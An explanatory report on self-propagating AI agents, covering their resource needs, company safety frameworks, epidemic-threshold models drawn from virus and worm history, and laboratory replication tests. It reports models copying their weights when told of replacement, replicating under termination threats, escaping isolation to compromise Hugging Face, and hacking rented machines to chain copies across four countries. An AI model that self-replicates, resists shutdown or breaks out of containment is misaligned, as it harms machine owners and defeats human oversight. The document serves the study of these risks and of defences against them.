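# Resource limits and takedown history as bounds on self-propagating AI agents

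## What is a self-propagating AI agent, and what does it need to keep running?

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines without a person directing each copy. When no person or organisation controls the copies, the process is called rogue replication. The subject combines the study of malicious software, which has spread between computers since the 1980s, with the much newer study of what language models can do when given tools.

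Such an agent is built around a trained model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the values of these numbers, and running the finished model to produce output is called inference. A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a much smaller program, known as scaffolding or a harness, gives it a goal, carries out the actions it proposes on a computer and feeds the results back to it, step after step. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built their agents this way in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, with actions such as running commands or operating a web browser.

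Two older kinds of malicious software are useful comparisons. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A botnet is a group of infected machines under common control, whose operators send instructions from one or more command servers. Police and companies can seize these servers, which leaves the machines infected but cuts off their orders. An AI agent that runs its own model on every machine doesn't need outside orders. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect this to make such a replicator hard to shut down. They add that it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware cannot do. However, ordinary malware is small, often a few megabytes or less, while an AI agent has to bring or fetch a whole model and then find a machine able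 to run it.

### What one copy needs

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a copy as successful only when the model on the new machine answered requests. For that, the new machine needs the model's weights, inference software, the harness, and the prompt that states the agent's goal. The weights make up nearly all of the data.

Memory is usually the tightest constraint. To run a model at a useful speed, a machine has to hold the model's weights in working memory, which takes roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. At two bytes each, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters fills 54 gigabytes and needs a data-centre graphics card or something close to it. A model with nine billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes about 4.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Both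 need some extra memory for the text they are processing. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and smaller models are generally less capable, so the machines that are easiest to find can run only the weaker agents.

Processing power determines how fast the copy works. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter in use. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Air and colleagues tested, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token, so it needs the memory of a large model but does much less arithmetic. A slow copy can still work, but setting up a successor takes many steps of reading, writing and correcting mistakes, and the longer this takes, the more time the machine's owner has to notice. Zhou and Freeman expect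 a population of agents on cheap household devices to take days to double.

The copy also needs a network connection. Inference can run offline, but an isolated copy cannot reach another machine or earn or spend money. Transferring 54 gigabytes of weights takes about 72 minutes at 100 megabits per second and about seven minutes at one gigabit per second. According to Zhou and Freeman, an agent could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site.

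Lastly, the copy needs continued access to the machine and electricity to keep it on. A reboot, software update, reinstallation or unpaid bill can end that access. Unlike the other requirements, this is one that a copy can meet at first and later fail.

### Open and closed models

Whether an agent can take its model with it depends first on who holds the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall them afterwards, because people who have the file can keep running it and sharing it. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the output.

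An agent built on a closed model could copy its harness to a hundred machines, but every copy would still need the developer's service, which it would reach through accounts the developer can close. This dependence creates a central point of control, as in a botnet, that self-contained agents lack. The limit disappears only if the model's weights leave the developer's control, so developers guard them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights.

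A closed model can get around the limit without theft by starting a line of copies of a different, possibly less capable model. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model on the target. The resulting copy did not depend on the company whose model had set it up.

### Taking machines or paying for them

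An agent can get its next machine by breaking into someone else's computer or by paying for one, typically by renting from a cloud provider. Air and colleagues studied the first method, as did Zhou and Freeman. Three years earlier, Kinniment and colleagues had focused more on money, which their agent would earn and use to obtain computing power.

An agent pays no rent for a computer it has taken over, and the owner pays for the electricity. The agent is limited by the supply of computers that are both vulnerable to it and powerful enough to run it. That supply shrinks as owners install patches, which are software updates that close security holes. Owners may also clean or replace machines the agent already occupies, even if they don't know it is there. For example, someone who reinstalls the operating system on a slow computer also removes the agent's copy.

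Renting gives the agent access to much better hardware without exploiting a security hole. But the agent has to pay every hour or month, so each copy must earn at least what it costs or be funded from elsewhere. The money has to pass through a payment rail, such as a card network, bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The provider may verify the customer's identity, known as a know-your-customer check, and can end the rental at once if it detects abuse. One provider may host many copies and could remove them together, whereas thousands of hijacked home devices have thousands of owners.

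The two routes can overlap. A copy on a hijacked cloud account uses a rented machine at another customer's expense, and either that customer or the provider can shut it down. The distinction still matters for estimating how far such agents could spread, because a measure that works on one route may do nothing on the other. Faster patching won't stop an agent that pays for its computing, for example, nor will strict identity checks affect one that never opens an account.

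### Release by a person and the agent's own initiative

A person might release a self-propagating agent on purpose, as criminals already release worms, or an agent given another task might begin copying itself without being told to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction for AI risks in general, separating misuse, where human intent creates the harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues goals that people did not intend.

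Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Their experiments measured only capability, since the prompt told the agent to copy itself. On propensity, they cite two earlier findings. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers set up both situations, so the results show that the behaviour occurs under some conditions but give little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

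An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives evidence from outside such set-ups, though it is more about models acting on their own initiative than about models copying themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

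Who or what started the replication also affects how long it can last. A person behind the agent may pay its bills, repair it and release it again after a setback, but police can identify and arrest that person. In rogue replication, the agent has no such support, and there is no operator to arrest. Some agents will start with a human operator and later go rogue, for instance when a criminal releases an agent and then loses control of it.

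### From METR's 2023 paper to company safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in July 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", by the dating in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The organisation still went by the name ARC Evals at the time. The paper by Kinniment and colleagues is its account of the idea. They called a system capable of it to the extent that the system could do four things by itself:

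- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else at its disposal, into extra computing capacity;
- set itself up on further machines, weights and scaffolding included, and make itself better;
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

The researchers deliberately left stealing the weights from a developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked. They worried that once a system could do all four things, the maximum harm would be hard to estimate, because one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish over years.

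They then tested four simple agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the wild, such as installing an open-weight model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers judged them far from capable of replicating in the wild, but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. Open-weight models have since copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratory tests, and METR returned to the subject in 2024 with an analysis of rogue replication.

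AI developers adopted the idea almost immediately. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, to September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this version tied levels of capability to required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Air and colleagues report that autonomous replication was at first one of the capabilities that triggered the third level, ASL-3. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 protections. A forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the older policy had addressed containment, including the danger of a model removing its own weights, while the new one addressed only security.

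Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. The thresholds in version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The threshold for misaligned AI is the closest to self-propagation, but it concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, mainly inside AI companies, rather than agents running on strangers' computers.

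OpenAI's policy moved in a similar direction. The company originally treated replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy, which version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI measures it and must have safeguards ready before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category, for risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, because OpenAI said its threat models were not mature enough. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer delays a release.

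The 2025 definition covers replication on instruction and on the model's "own initiative", but it excludes cases that also draw on capabilities in a Tracked Category, such as cybersecurity. On a literal reading, an agent that spread through advanced hacking would fall under the cybersecurity rules, and the replication category would mostly cover agents that get onto new machines by paying for them or persuading people to give them access.

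OpenAI's treatment of the subject may change again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework already includes, as an example of its highest tier for loss of control, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

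Three months after version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect, Zhou and Freeman, writing for the same company, estimated that small models might be only months away from replicating on household devices. So these revisions don't mean that the companies think replication is out of reach. Company frameworks are limited in any case, because each binds only the developer that wrote it, and anyone can run another developer's open-weight model.

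METR's four abilities and the company thresholds both measure what an agent can do. The copies of an agent with all four abilities could still die out if patches, clean-ups, closed accounts and arrests removed them quickly enough, while a much less capable agent could persist on machines that nobody maintained. Whether a population of copies lasts depends on whether new copies appear faster than owners, providers and police remove them.

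## What is an epidemic threshold, and does malicious software have one?

Epidemiologists describe this balance with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes before it ends. For a self-propagating AI agent, R is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before its removal. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. Below it, each generation of copies is smaller than the one before until none are left, while above it the population can grow.

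### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The best-known model of an epidemic divides a population into three groups. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) defines susceptible members as those who can catch the infection, infected members as those who have it and can pass it on, and recovered members as those who are immune or have died. For malicious software, the members are machines. A susceptible machine has the security hole that the software needs, an infected machine is running the software, and a recovered machine is clean and patched.

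Suppose that an infected machine would infect b others per day if all the others were susceptible, and that owners clean and patch a fraction d of the infected machines each day. If s is the share of machines that are still susceptible and i is the share that are infected, then:

change in i per day = (b × s × i) − (d × i)

The first term includes s because an attempt on a machine that is already infected or patched causes no new infection. Infections rise while b × s > d. At the start, when nearly every machine is susceptible, that means b > d, or R = b/d > 1. Later the outbreak runs short of susceptible machines and slows down, even if defenders do nothing more. With R = 2, the number of infected machines peaks when half of all machines are still susceptible, and about 80% have been infected by the time the outbreak ends.

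An outbreak in this model always ends. In a common variant, the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, recovery gives no immunity, so a cleaned machine can be infected again. This fits a machine whose owner deletes the malicious software but leaves the security hole open. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that such an infection can persist indefinitely at a steady level.

### The birth-death model and the role of luck

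While copies are few compared with the machines available, s stays close to 1 and can be dropped from the equation. This leaves the birth-death model, in which each copy produces b new copies per day and has a chance d of being lost each day. A copy lasts 1/d days on average, so it produces b/d others over its life, which again gives R = b/d. The average population grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate b − d, so R determines whether a population can grow and b − d determines how fast. If b and d were both a hundred times larger, R would be the same, but the population would grow or shrink a hundred times faster.

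Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use an equation of this form for AI agents that work independently. In each interval of time, an agent's attempt to add to the population succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members, so R is κq/μ. They count only active systems that can help add more. Copies that run but can never reproduce and weights stored on a disk add nothing to b.

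R is an average, so a small population can die out by chance even when R is above 1. Let x be the probability that a single copy's line dies out. The copy is either lost before it reproduces, with probability d/(b + d), or makes a second copy first, with probability b/(b + d). If it makes a second copy, both lines must die out, which has probability x². So x = (d + bx²)/(b + d), and when b is greater than d, the relevant solution is x = d/b = 1/R. If R is 1 or less, extinction is certain. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the equivalent result that a single case leads to a major epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R. With n starting cases and R above 1, every line must die out, so the probability of extinction is (1/R)ⁿ.

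### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose each copy of an agent produces one new copy every 20 days on average, so b = 0.05 per day. Whether the number of copies grows or shrinks then depends on how long each copy lasts.

| Average lifetime | Removal rate d | R | Average population | Extinction from one copy | Extinction from ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.10 | 0.5 | halves every 14 days | certain | certain |
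| 20 days | 0.05 | 1 | stays level | certain, but can take very long | certain, but can take very long |
| 25 days | 0.04 | 1.25 | doubles every 69 days | 80% | 11% |
| 40 days | 0.025 | 2 | doubles every 28 days | 50% | 0.1% |

With a 10-day lifetime, even a thousand copies would shrink to about ten in three months. With a 40-day lifetime, the same agent doubles its numbers about every 28 days. The line started by a single copy still dies out half the time, but if the agent starts with ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about one in a thousand. An agent that someone releases on many machines at once is therefore much more likely to survive the early stage than one that escapes as a single copy.

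Suppose defenders delete 90% of the copies in a single operation, and then conditions return to normal, with R still 2. A population of 1,000 falls to 100 and is back at 1,000 after about 92 days. If defenders delete 99%, recovery takes about 184 days. Each further tenfold cut adds 92 days, provided enough copies survive for the averages to hold.

The same operation can eliminate a small population. If defenders had a 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, the agent would have about a 60% chance of dying out, either at once or later when the few surviving copies failed. With 1,000 copies, its chance of dying out would be practically zero.

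A lasting rise in the removal rate, by contrast, can push R below 1. If defenders keep d above 0.05 per day, so that copies last less than 20 days on average, the population shrinks for as long as they keep it up. A smaller rise still slows growth. Cutting the average lifetime from 40 days to 25 leaves R at 1.25, but the population then takes 69 days to double instead of 28.

### The ceiling on population size

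Exponential growth eventually stops because only so many machines can run the software. This limit on the population is separate from the threshold. An agent with an R well above 1 can still level off at a few hundred copies if only a few hundred machines suit it. An agent whose copies disappear before they reproduce will die out even if millions of machines could run it.

When owners clean machines without patching them, the number of copies levels off at a fraction 1 − 1/R of the machines that could run the agent. If the agent in the example could run on 10,000 machines and R started at 2, it would level off at about 5,000 copies. Half of its attempts would then land on machines it already occupied, so each copy would produce only one replacement on average.

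The supply of suitable machines can also affect R. If an agent has to search for them more or less at random, patching half of them doubles the average time it needs to find one. In the example, this halves b and lowers R from 2 to 1. Patching then both lowers the ceiling and pushes the population towards the threshold. If finding machines is easy and copying is the slow step, the same patching would lower the ceiling but might hardly change R until few machines were left. An agent that rents its machines is limited by money instead, and its ceiling is the number of copies its income can support.

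### Computer viruses in the early 1990s

Steve White and Jeffrey Kephart of IBM applied these models to computer viruses, which at the time spread mostly on shared floppy disks. The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) dates their first such application to 1991. IBM also recorded every virus incident in a group of several hundred thousand PCs over six years, which let them check the theory against data.

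*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes a model in which an infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another (the birth rate) and some chance of being found and cleaned (the death rate). In one simulation with 100 machines, the birth rate was five times the death rate, and the virus spread and then levelled off. In another, the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, and the virus reached a few machines before disappearing.

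The incident records fitted this picture in one respect, since fewer than 10% of the thousands of existing viruses had ever appeared in a real incident in the monitored group. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. The records can't show how many were below it, because a virus that never appears may also have died out by chance, or its author may never have released it.

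The successful viruses were harder to explain, because they took months or years to become common instead of growing exponentially, and even the most common reached only a small percentage of computers. White and colleagues attributed the slow growth to people mostly sharing disks with the same few others. An infected machine's usual contacts soon had the virus too, so most of its later contacts infected no new machines. Kephart and White also suggested that well-run companies had so few infections because staff who found one infected machine checked the machines around it, and so removed several copies for each one noticed.

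Two episodes from this period resemble the two kinds of removal in the worked example. In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of computers on 6 March. The disaster didn't happen, but people around the world bought anti-virus software, checked their machines and found many other viruses. Incident reports fell for a few months and then rose again. The mass clean-up had left the conditions for spreading much as they had been.

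The Jerusalem virus, which infected program files, shows a lasting change. It was among the most common viruses in 1990, but the monitored group had only five incidents in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995. White and colleagues traced the decline to the arrival of Microsoft Windows, which often failed to start on a machine with such a virus. Users then had to repair or reinstall the system, which removed the virus, often without their knowing it was there. The researchers had predicted in 1994 that viruses of this type would keep declining while those that didn't interfere with Windows would spread, and both happened. Anti-virus software doesn't explain the difference, because it detected both types.

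### Code Red and Slammer

Internet worms gave a cleaner test of the mathematics. The version of the Code Red worm that began spreading on 19 July 2001 attacked web servers running Microsoft software and chose its targets at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled it with one equation, where a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected and K is the number of servers that one infected server could find and infect per hour at the start:

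change in a per hour = K × a × (1 − a)

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. It rises exponentially at first, slows as uninfected servers become scarce and flattens near 100%. Hourly records of the worm's connection attempts at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, followed such a curve closely with K = 1.8. The worm had reached most of the servers available to it a few hours before its code made it stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time.

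Some copies survived on machines with wrong clocks, and the worm started again on 1 August. This time K was about 0.7. Since the program had not changed, Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed most of the vulnerable servers in the meantime, leaving a little under 40%. Having fewer machines to infect slowed the worm but wasn't nearly enough to stop it, and it kept returning each month.

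The equation fits well without a removal term, which shows that clean-up was too slow to matter on the first day, but the fit doesn't show where the threshold was. At 1.8 new infections an hour per infected server, owners would have had to clean each server within about 33 minutes, on average, to keep R below 1. If they had taken a day, R would have been about 43.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Many network operators began blocking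 the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Keeping R below 1 would have required removing each copy within roughly ten seconds.

Bandwidth, as well as the supply of machines, limited Slammer's spread. After about three minutes, the worm's own traffic had filled parts of the network, and additional copies had to compete for the same bandwidth. Slammer was only 376 bytes, so an AI agent that has to move gigabytes of weights could reach a bandwidth limit with far fewer copies. Slammer outran human defenders, but such an agent would spread too slowly to do so. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of agents on household devices would take days to double, which is thousands of times longer than Slammer's doubling time.

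### Can the threshold disappear?

All these calculations assume that each machine can infect roughly the same number of others. But real networks can have a small number of hubs with thousands of connections, while most members have only a few. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied infections without lasting immunity on such networks in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* and found no threshold. However weak the infection was, it could persist if the network was large enough, because it kept circulating through the hubs.

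However, the infections that survive this way can be very rare. In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, each member had six connections on average. If every member had exactly six, an infection would die out unless its rate of spread per connection was at least about one-sixth of the recovery rate. At 0.05 times the recovery rate, less than a third of that threshold, about 0.25% of members in the uneven network would still be infected, by their formula.

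They proposed this to explain a puzzle in the virus data. Among 814 viruses reported to the journal *Virus Bulletin* between 1996 and 2000, many disappeared within two months, but the survivors typically lasted six to 14 months, depending on their type, even though anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks. These survivors remained rare throughout. Under the older models, an infection persists at such a low level only if its R is just above 1, which is unlikely to have been true of every surviving virus.

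In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* (2002), Eguíluz and Klemm disputed how general the result was, because it assumed random connections. When they simulated networks in which hubs connect mainly to members with few connections, a threshold reappeared. It also appeared on maps of the actual internet, at least ten times higher than the standard formula for random networks predicted. The following year, *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* argued that such patterns of connection cannot restore the threshold on an infinitely large scale-free network. Real networks are finite and do have a threshold, but according to *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, a model that gives every member roughly the same number of connections can seriously overestimate it.

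Later work found that immunity matters as much as the shape of the network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, traced the lack of a threshold to the largest hub. If recovery brings no immunity, the hub can infect its neighbours, recover and catch the infection back from them, so together they can sustain it without the rest of the network. A hub with 10,000 connections can do this when the infection rate per connection is only 1% of the recovery rate. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, extended the result to a broad class of random networks with uneven numbers of connections.

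If recovery brings permanent immunity, a hub can catch the infection only once, and the threshold disappears only on the most uneven networks. Even temporary immunity can restore the threshold on other networks, according to *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015). In software, patching a machine provides the immunity that cleaning alone doesn't. A heavily connected machine that its owner repeatedly cleans but never patches could keep an otherwise weak infection alive.

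How much of this applies to AI agents depends on how copies reach new machines. Code Red could try any address on the internet, so hubs made little difference and the simple equation worked. An agent that moved through shared accounts and trusted connections would spread through a much more uneven network. Defenders could benefit from that too, because protecting a few hubs would then do far more than protecting the same number of randomly chosen machines.

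### What it means to lower the threshold

The threshold is always R = 1, so "lowering" it means allowing a population to reach R = 1 under conditions that were previously not good enough. If copies last 10 days, an agent needs to produce a new one every 10 days to keep its numbers steady. If they last 40 days, one every 40 days is enough, so a slower or less capable agent can persist. Anything that helps copies survive longer therefore reduces the copying ability an agent needs, and anything that speeds up copying reduces how long copies need to survive.

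Crawley and Tanaka's equation likewise has a minimum success rate of μ/κ per attempt. An agent that fails nine times out of ten can still sustain a population if each success produces enough new copies, or if few enough copies are lost between attempts. A low success rate in a laboratory test therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is below the threshold.

### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

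The simple models treat b and d as constants. For a conventional worm, b is nearly constant because the worm's program stays the same and it can only use the security holes its author chose. An AI agent could change its approach. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses a language model to tailor its strategy to each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Against such software, a patch that closes one hole may protect fewer machines than it would against Code Red. A population that starts below the threshold could also cross it if some copies find a better method and pass it on.

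The birth-death model also assumes that R doesn't depend on population size, so 1,000 copies have the same R as ten. Agents that work together could break this assumption. Crawley and Tanaka also consider agents that try to gain resources jointly, with a chance of success that rises with their number. This creates a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both cases. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

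In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses. Working together helps only a little, since each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Still, a population of more than about 460 can sustain itself. A test on 16 agents would miss this, because a group that small dies out. The critical size also means that a single large clean-up can be enough. In the earlier example, a population cut from 1,000 to 100 grew back, but here 100 is below the critical size, so the survivors would dwindle.

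Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and chose the numbers for illustration. They assume that a successful attempt lets every member add copies, that resources don't run short, and that larger populations are no easier to detect. They also point out that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether real groups have a critical size or how large it would be.

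Defenders also change their behaviour as an outbreak grows. Ten copies may go unnoticed for months, while 10,000 will probably attract security companies, journalists and the police. The removal rate would then rise with the population, and growth could stop long before suitable machines ran out. The removal rate could fall again once attention moved elsewhere, leaving a small population in place, as happened with the worm Conficker. An R estimated from the first weeks of an outbreak may therefore be a poor guide to the following year.

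Losses also tend to come in bursts. The models remove copies one at a time and independently, but a cloud provider can close an account with hundreds of copies on it, and a takedown can disable most of a botnet in a day. If ten copies run with one provider, their chances of survival aren't independent, so the one-in-a-thousand figure for their extinction is far too low. Large populations can survive occasional bursts more easily. With R = 2 as in the example, an operation that deleted 90% of copies would have to recur at least once every 92 days to stop long-term growth. One such operation a year would undo only about three months of growth, and some botnets have grown back after takedowns.

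Finally, copies can differ greatly in how many successors they leave. No one has published measurements of this variation for self-copying agents in the wild, but several groups have studied how harmful instructions or behaviour spread between AI agents that are already running. In simulations of this kind, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53% of 318 affected agents never affected another, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. If copying were more uneven than the birth-death model assumes, early extinction would be more likely. For example, if R were still 2 but 45% of copies left no successor instead of a third, a single copy could die out 64% of the time instead of 50%, and ten copies about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

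Reproduction numbers from these studies don't carry over to self-copying, because an agent that picks up a harmful instruction already has a machine, a model and someone paying for both. Some studies also define the number differently. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects values between 2.0 and 4.2 by multiplying an assumed five contacts per cycle by the chance of infection at each contact. The result is the number of new infections per cycle, which corresponds to b and must be divided by the removal rate to give R. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured one input to R but did not estimate R itself. The agents it tested took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they had to continue work in which another model had already begun to misbehave.

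## How fast have AI agents copied themselves in laboratory tests, and on what hardware?

Laboratory tests give some idea of b, the rate at which each copy produces new ones. In the earliest tests, researchers gave the agent a place to put its copy. In several tests from 2026, agents had to break into the next machine first. The tests differ in what they count as a copy, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's researchers have run models on hardware as cheap as a TV box.

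### Tests that supplied the next machine

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the necessary steps and were improving quickly.

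In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. That score is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about a even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also tested the skills separately, but an agent copying itself needs them one after another. An agent that completes each step of an eight-step job 90% of the time finishes the whole job only 43% of the time.

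In a 2025 study from Fudan University in China, 11 of 32 AI systems set up a working copy of themselves without human help. One of the 11 was built on a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Another open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. These agents already had access to the place where the copy would run, so they didn't have to break in. In the Fudan team's first experiments, copying took roughly 30 steps of routine command-line work and produced a second copy elsewhere on the file system.

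In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate under pressures such as a threat of termination. Copying was even easier in this experiment because the cluster's management software starts additional copies on request. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly models would spread to machines they hadn't been given.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

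Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research combined the two parts in May 2026. Each run in their main experiment used one server with two containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other held a website that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The agent had to take control of the second container and get a model running there. The whole project included more than 1,000 runs and 22 versions of the instructions.

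The table gives the results against the first target. Many runs ended with the model refusing the task, so the last two columns show the success rate excluding and including those runs.

| Model directing the attempt | Model it installed | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 | 16% | 14% |
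| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 | 33% | 27% |

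The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. Both models were copying the open-weight Qwen model, not themselves, so the 81% counts toward R only for copies that Claude sets up. When a Qwen copy has to produce the next one, Qwen's own success rate applies, which was 19% in this test. Claude could keep installing copies, but only while it had a working account. Air and colleagues treat the Claude result mainly as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up.

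The open-weight models copied themselves, but they needed expensive hardware to do it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two Nvidia H100s and the smaller models on a single A100. Both are data-centre graphics cards, and the ones in this test had 80 gigabytes of memory each.

For most of these models, breaking into the target was easier than getting a working copy running there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of attempts but had a working copy there in only 19%. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 81% and 13%. Many attempts failed after the break-in, when the agent had to find its own files, move them and start the model.

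Real break-ins would probably be harder, because every test target had a single weakness of low difficulty and no further defences behind it. If the rate of successful break-ins fell to a tenth against real targets, the rate of working copies would fall by at least as much, however good the agent was at installing models.

### A chain across four countries

Air and colleagues first used containers to test whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a successful copy and started a new run from it against a different target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. In a stricter version, the agent also had to start its successor on the next attack without help from the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in two of 32 of these runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in one of 16.

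The researchers then moved from containers to four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with an 80-gigabyte GPU. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the American machine, that copy took over the Finnish machine, and the copy there took over the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness to find. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

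Any projection from the 54-minute figure depends heavily on the assumed success rate. If every attempt worked and each copy produced another every 54 minutes, a single copy would become more than 100 million within a day. In the container tests, however, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one attempt in three. At that rate, if a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each copy needs about 2 hours and 40 minutes to produce another, and a single copy becomes roughly 500 in a day.

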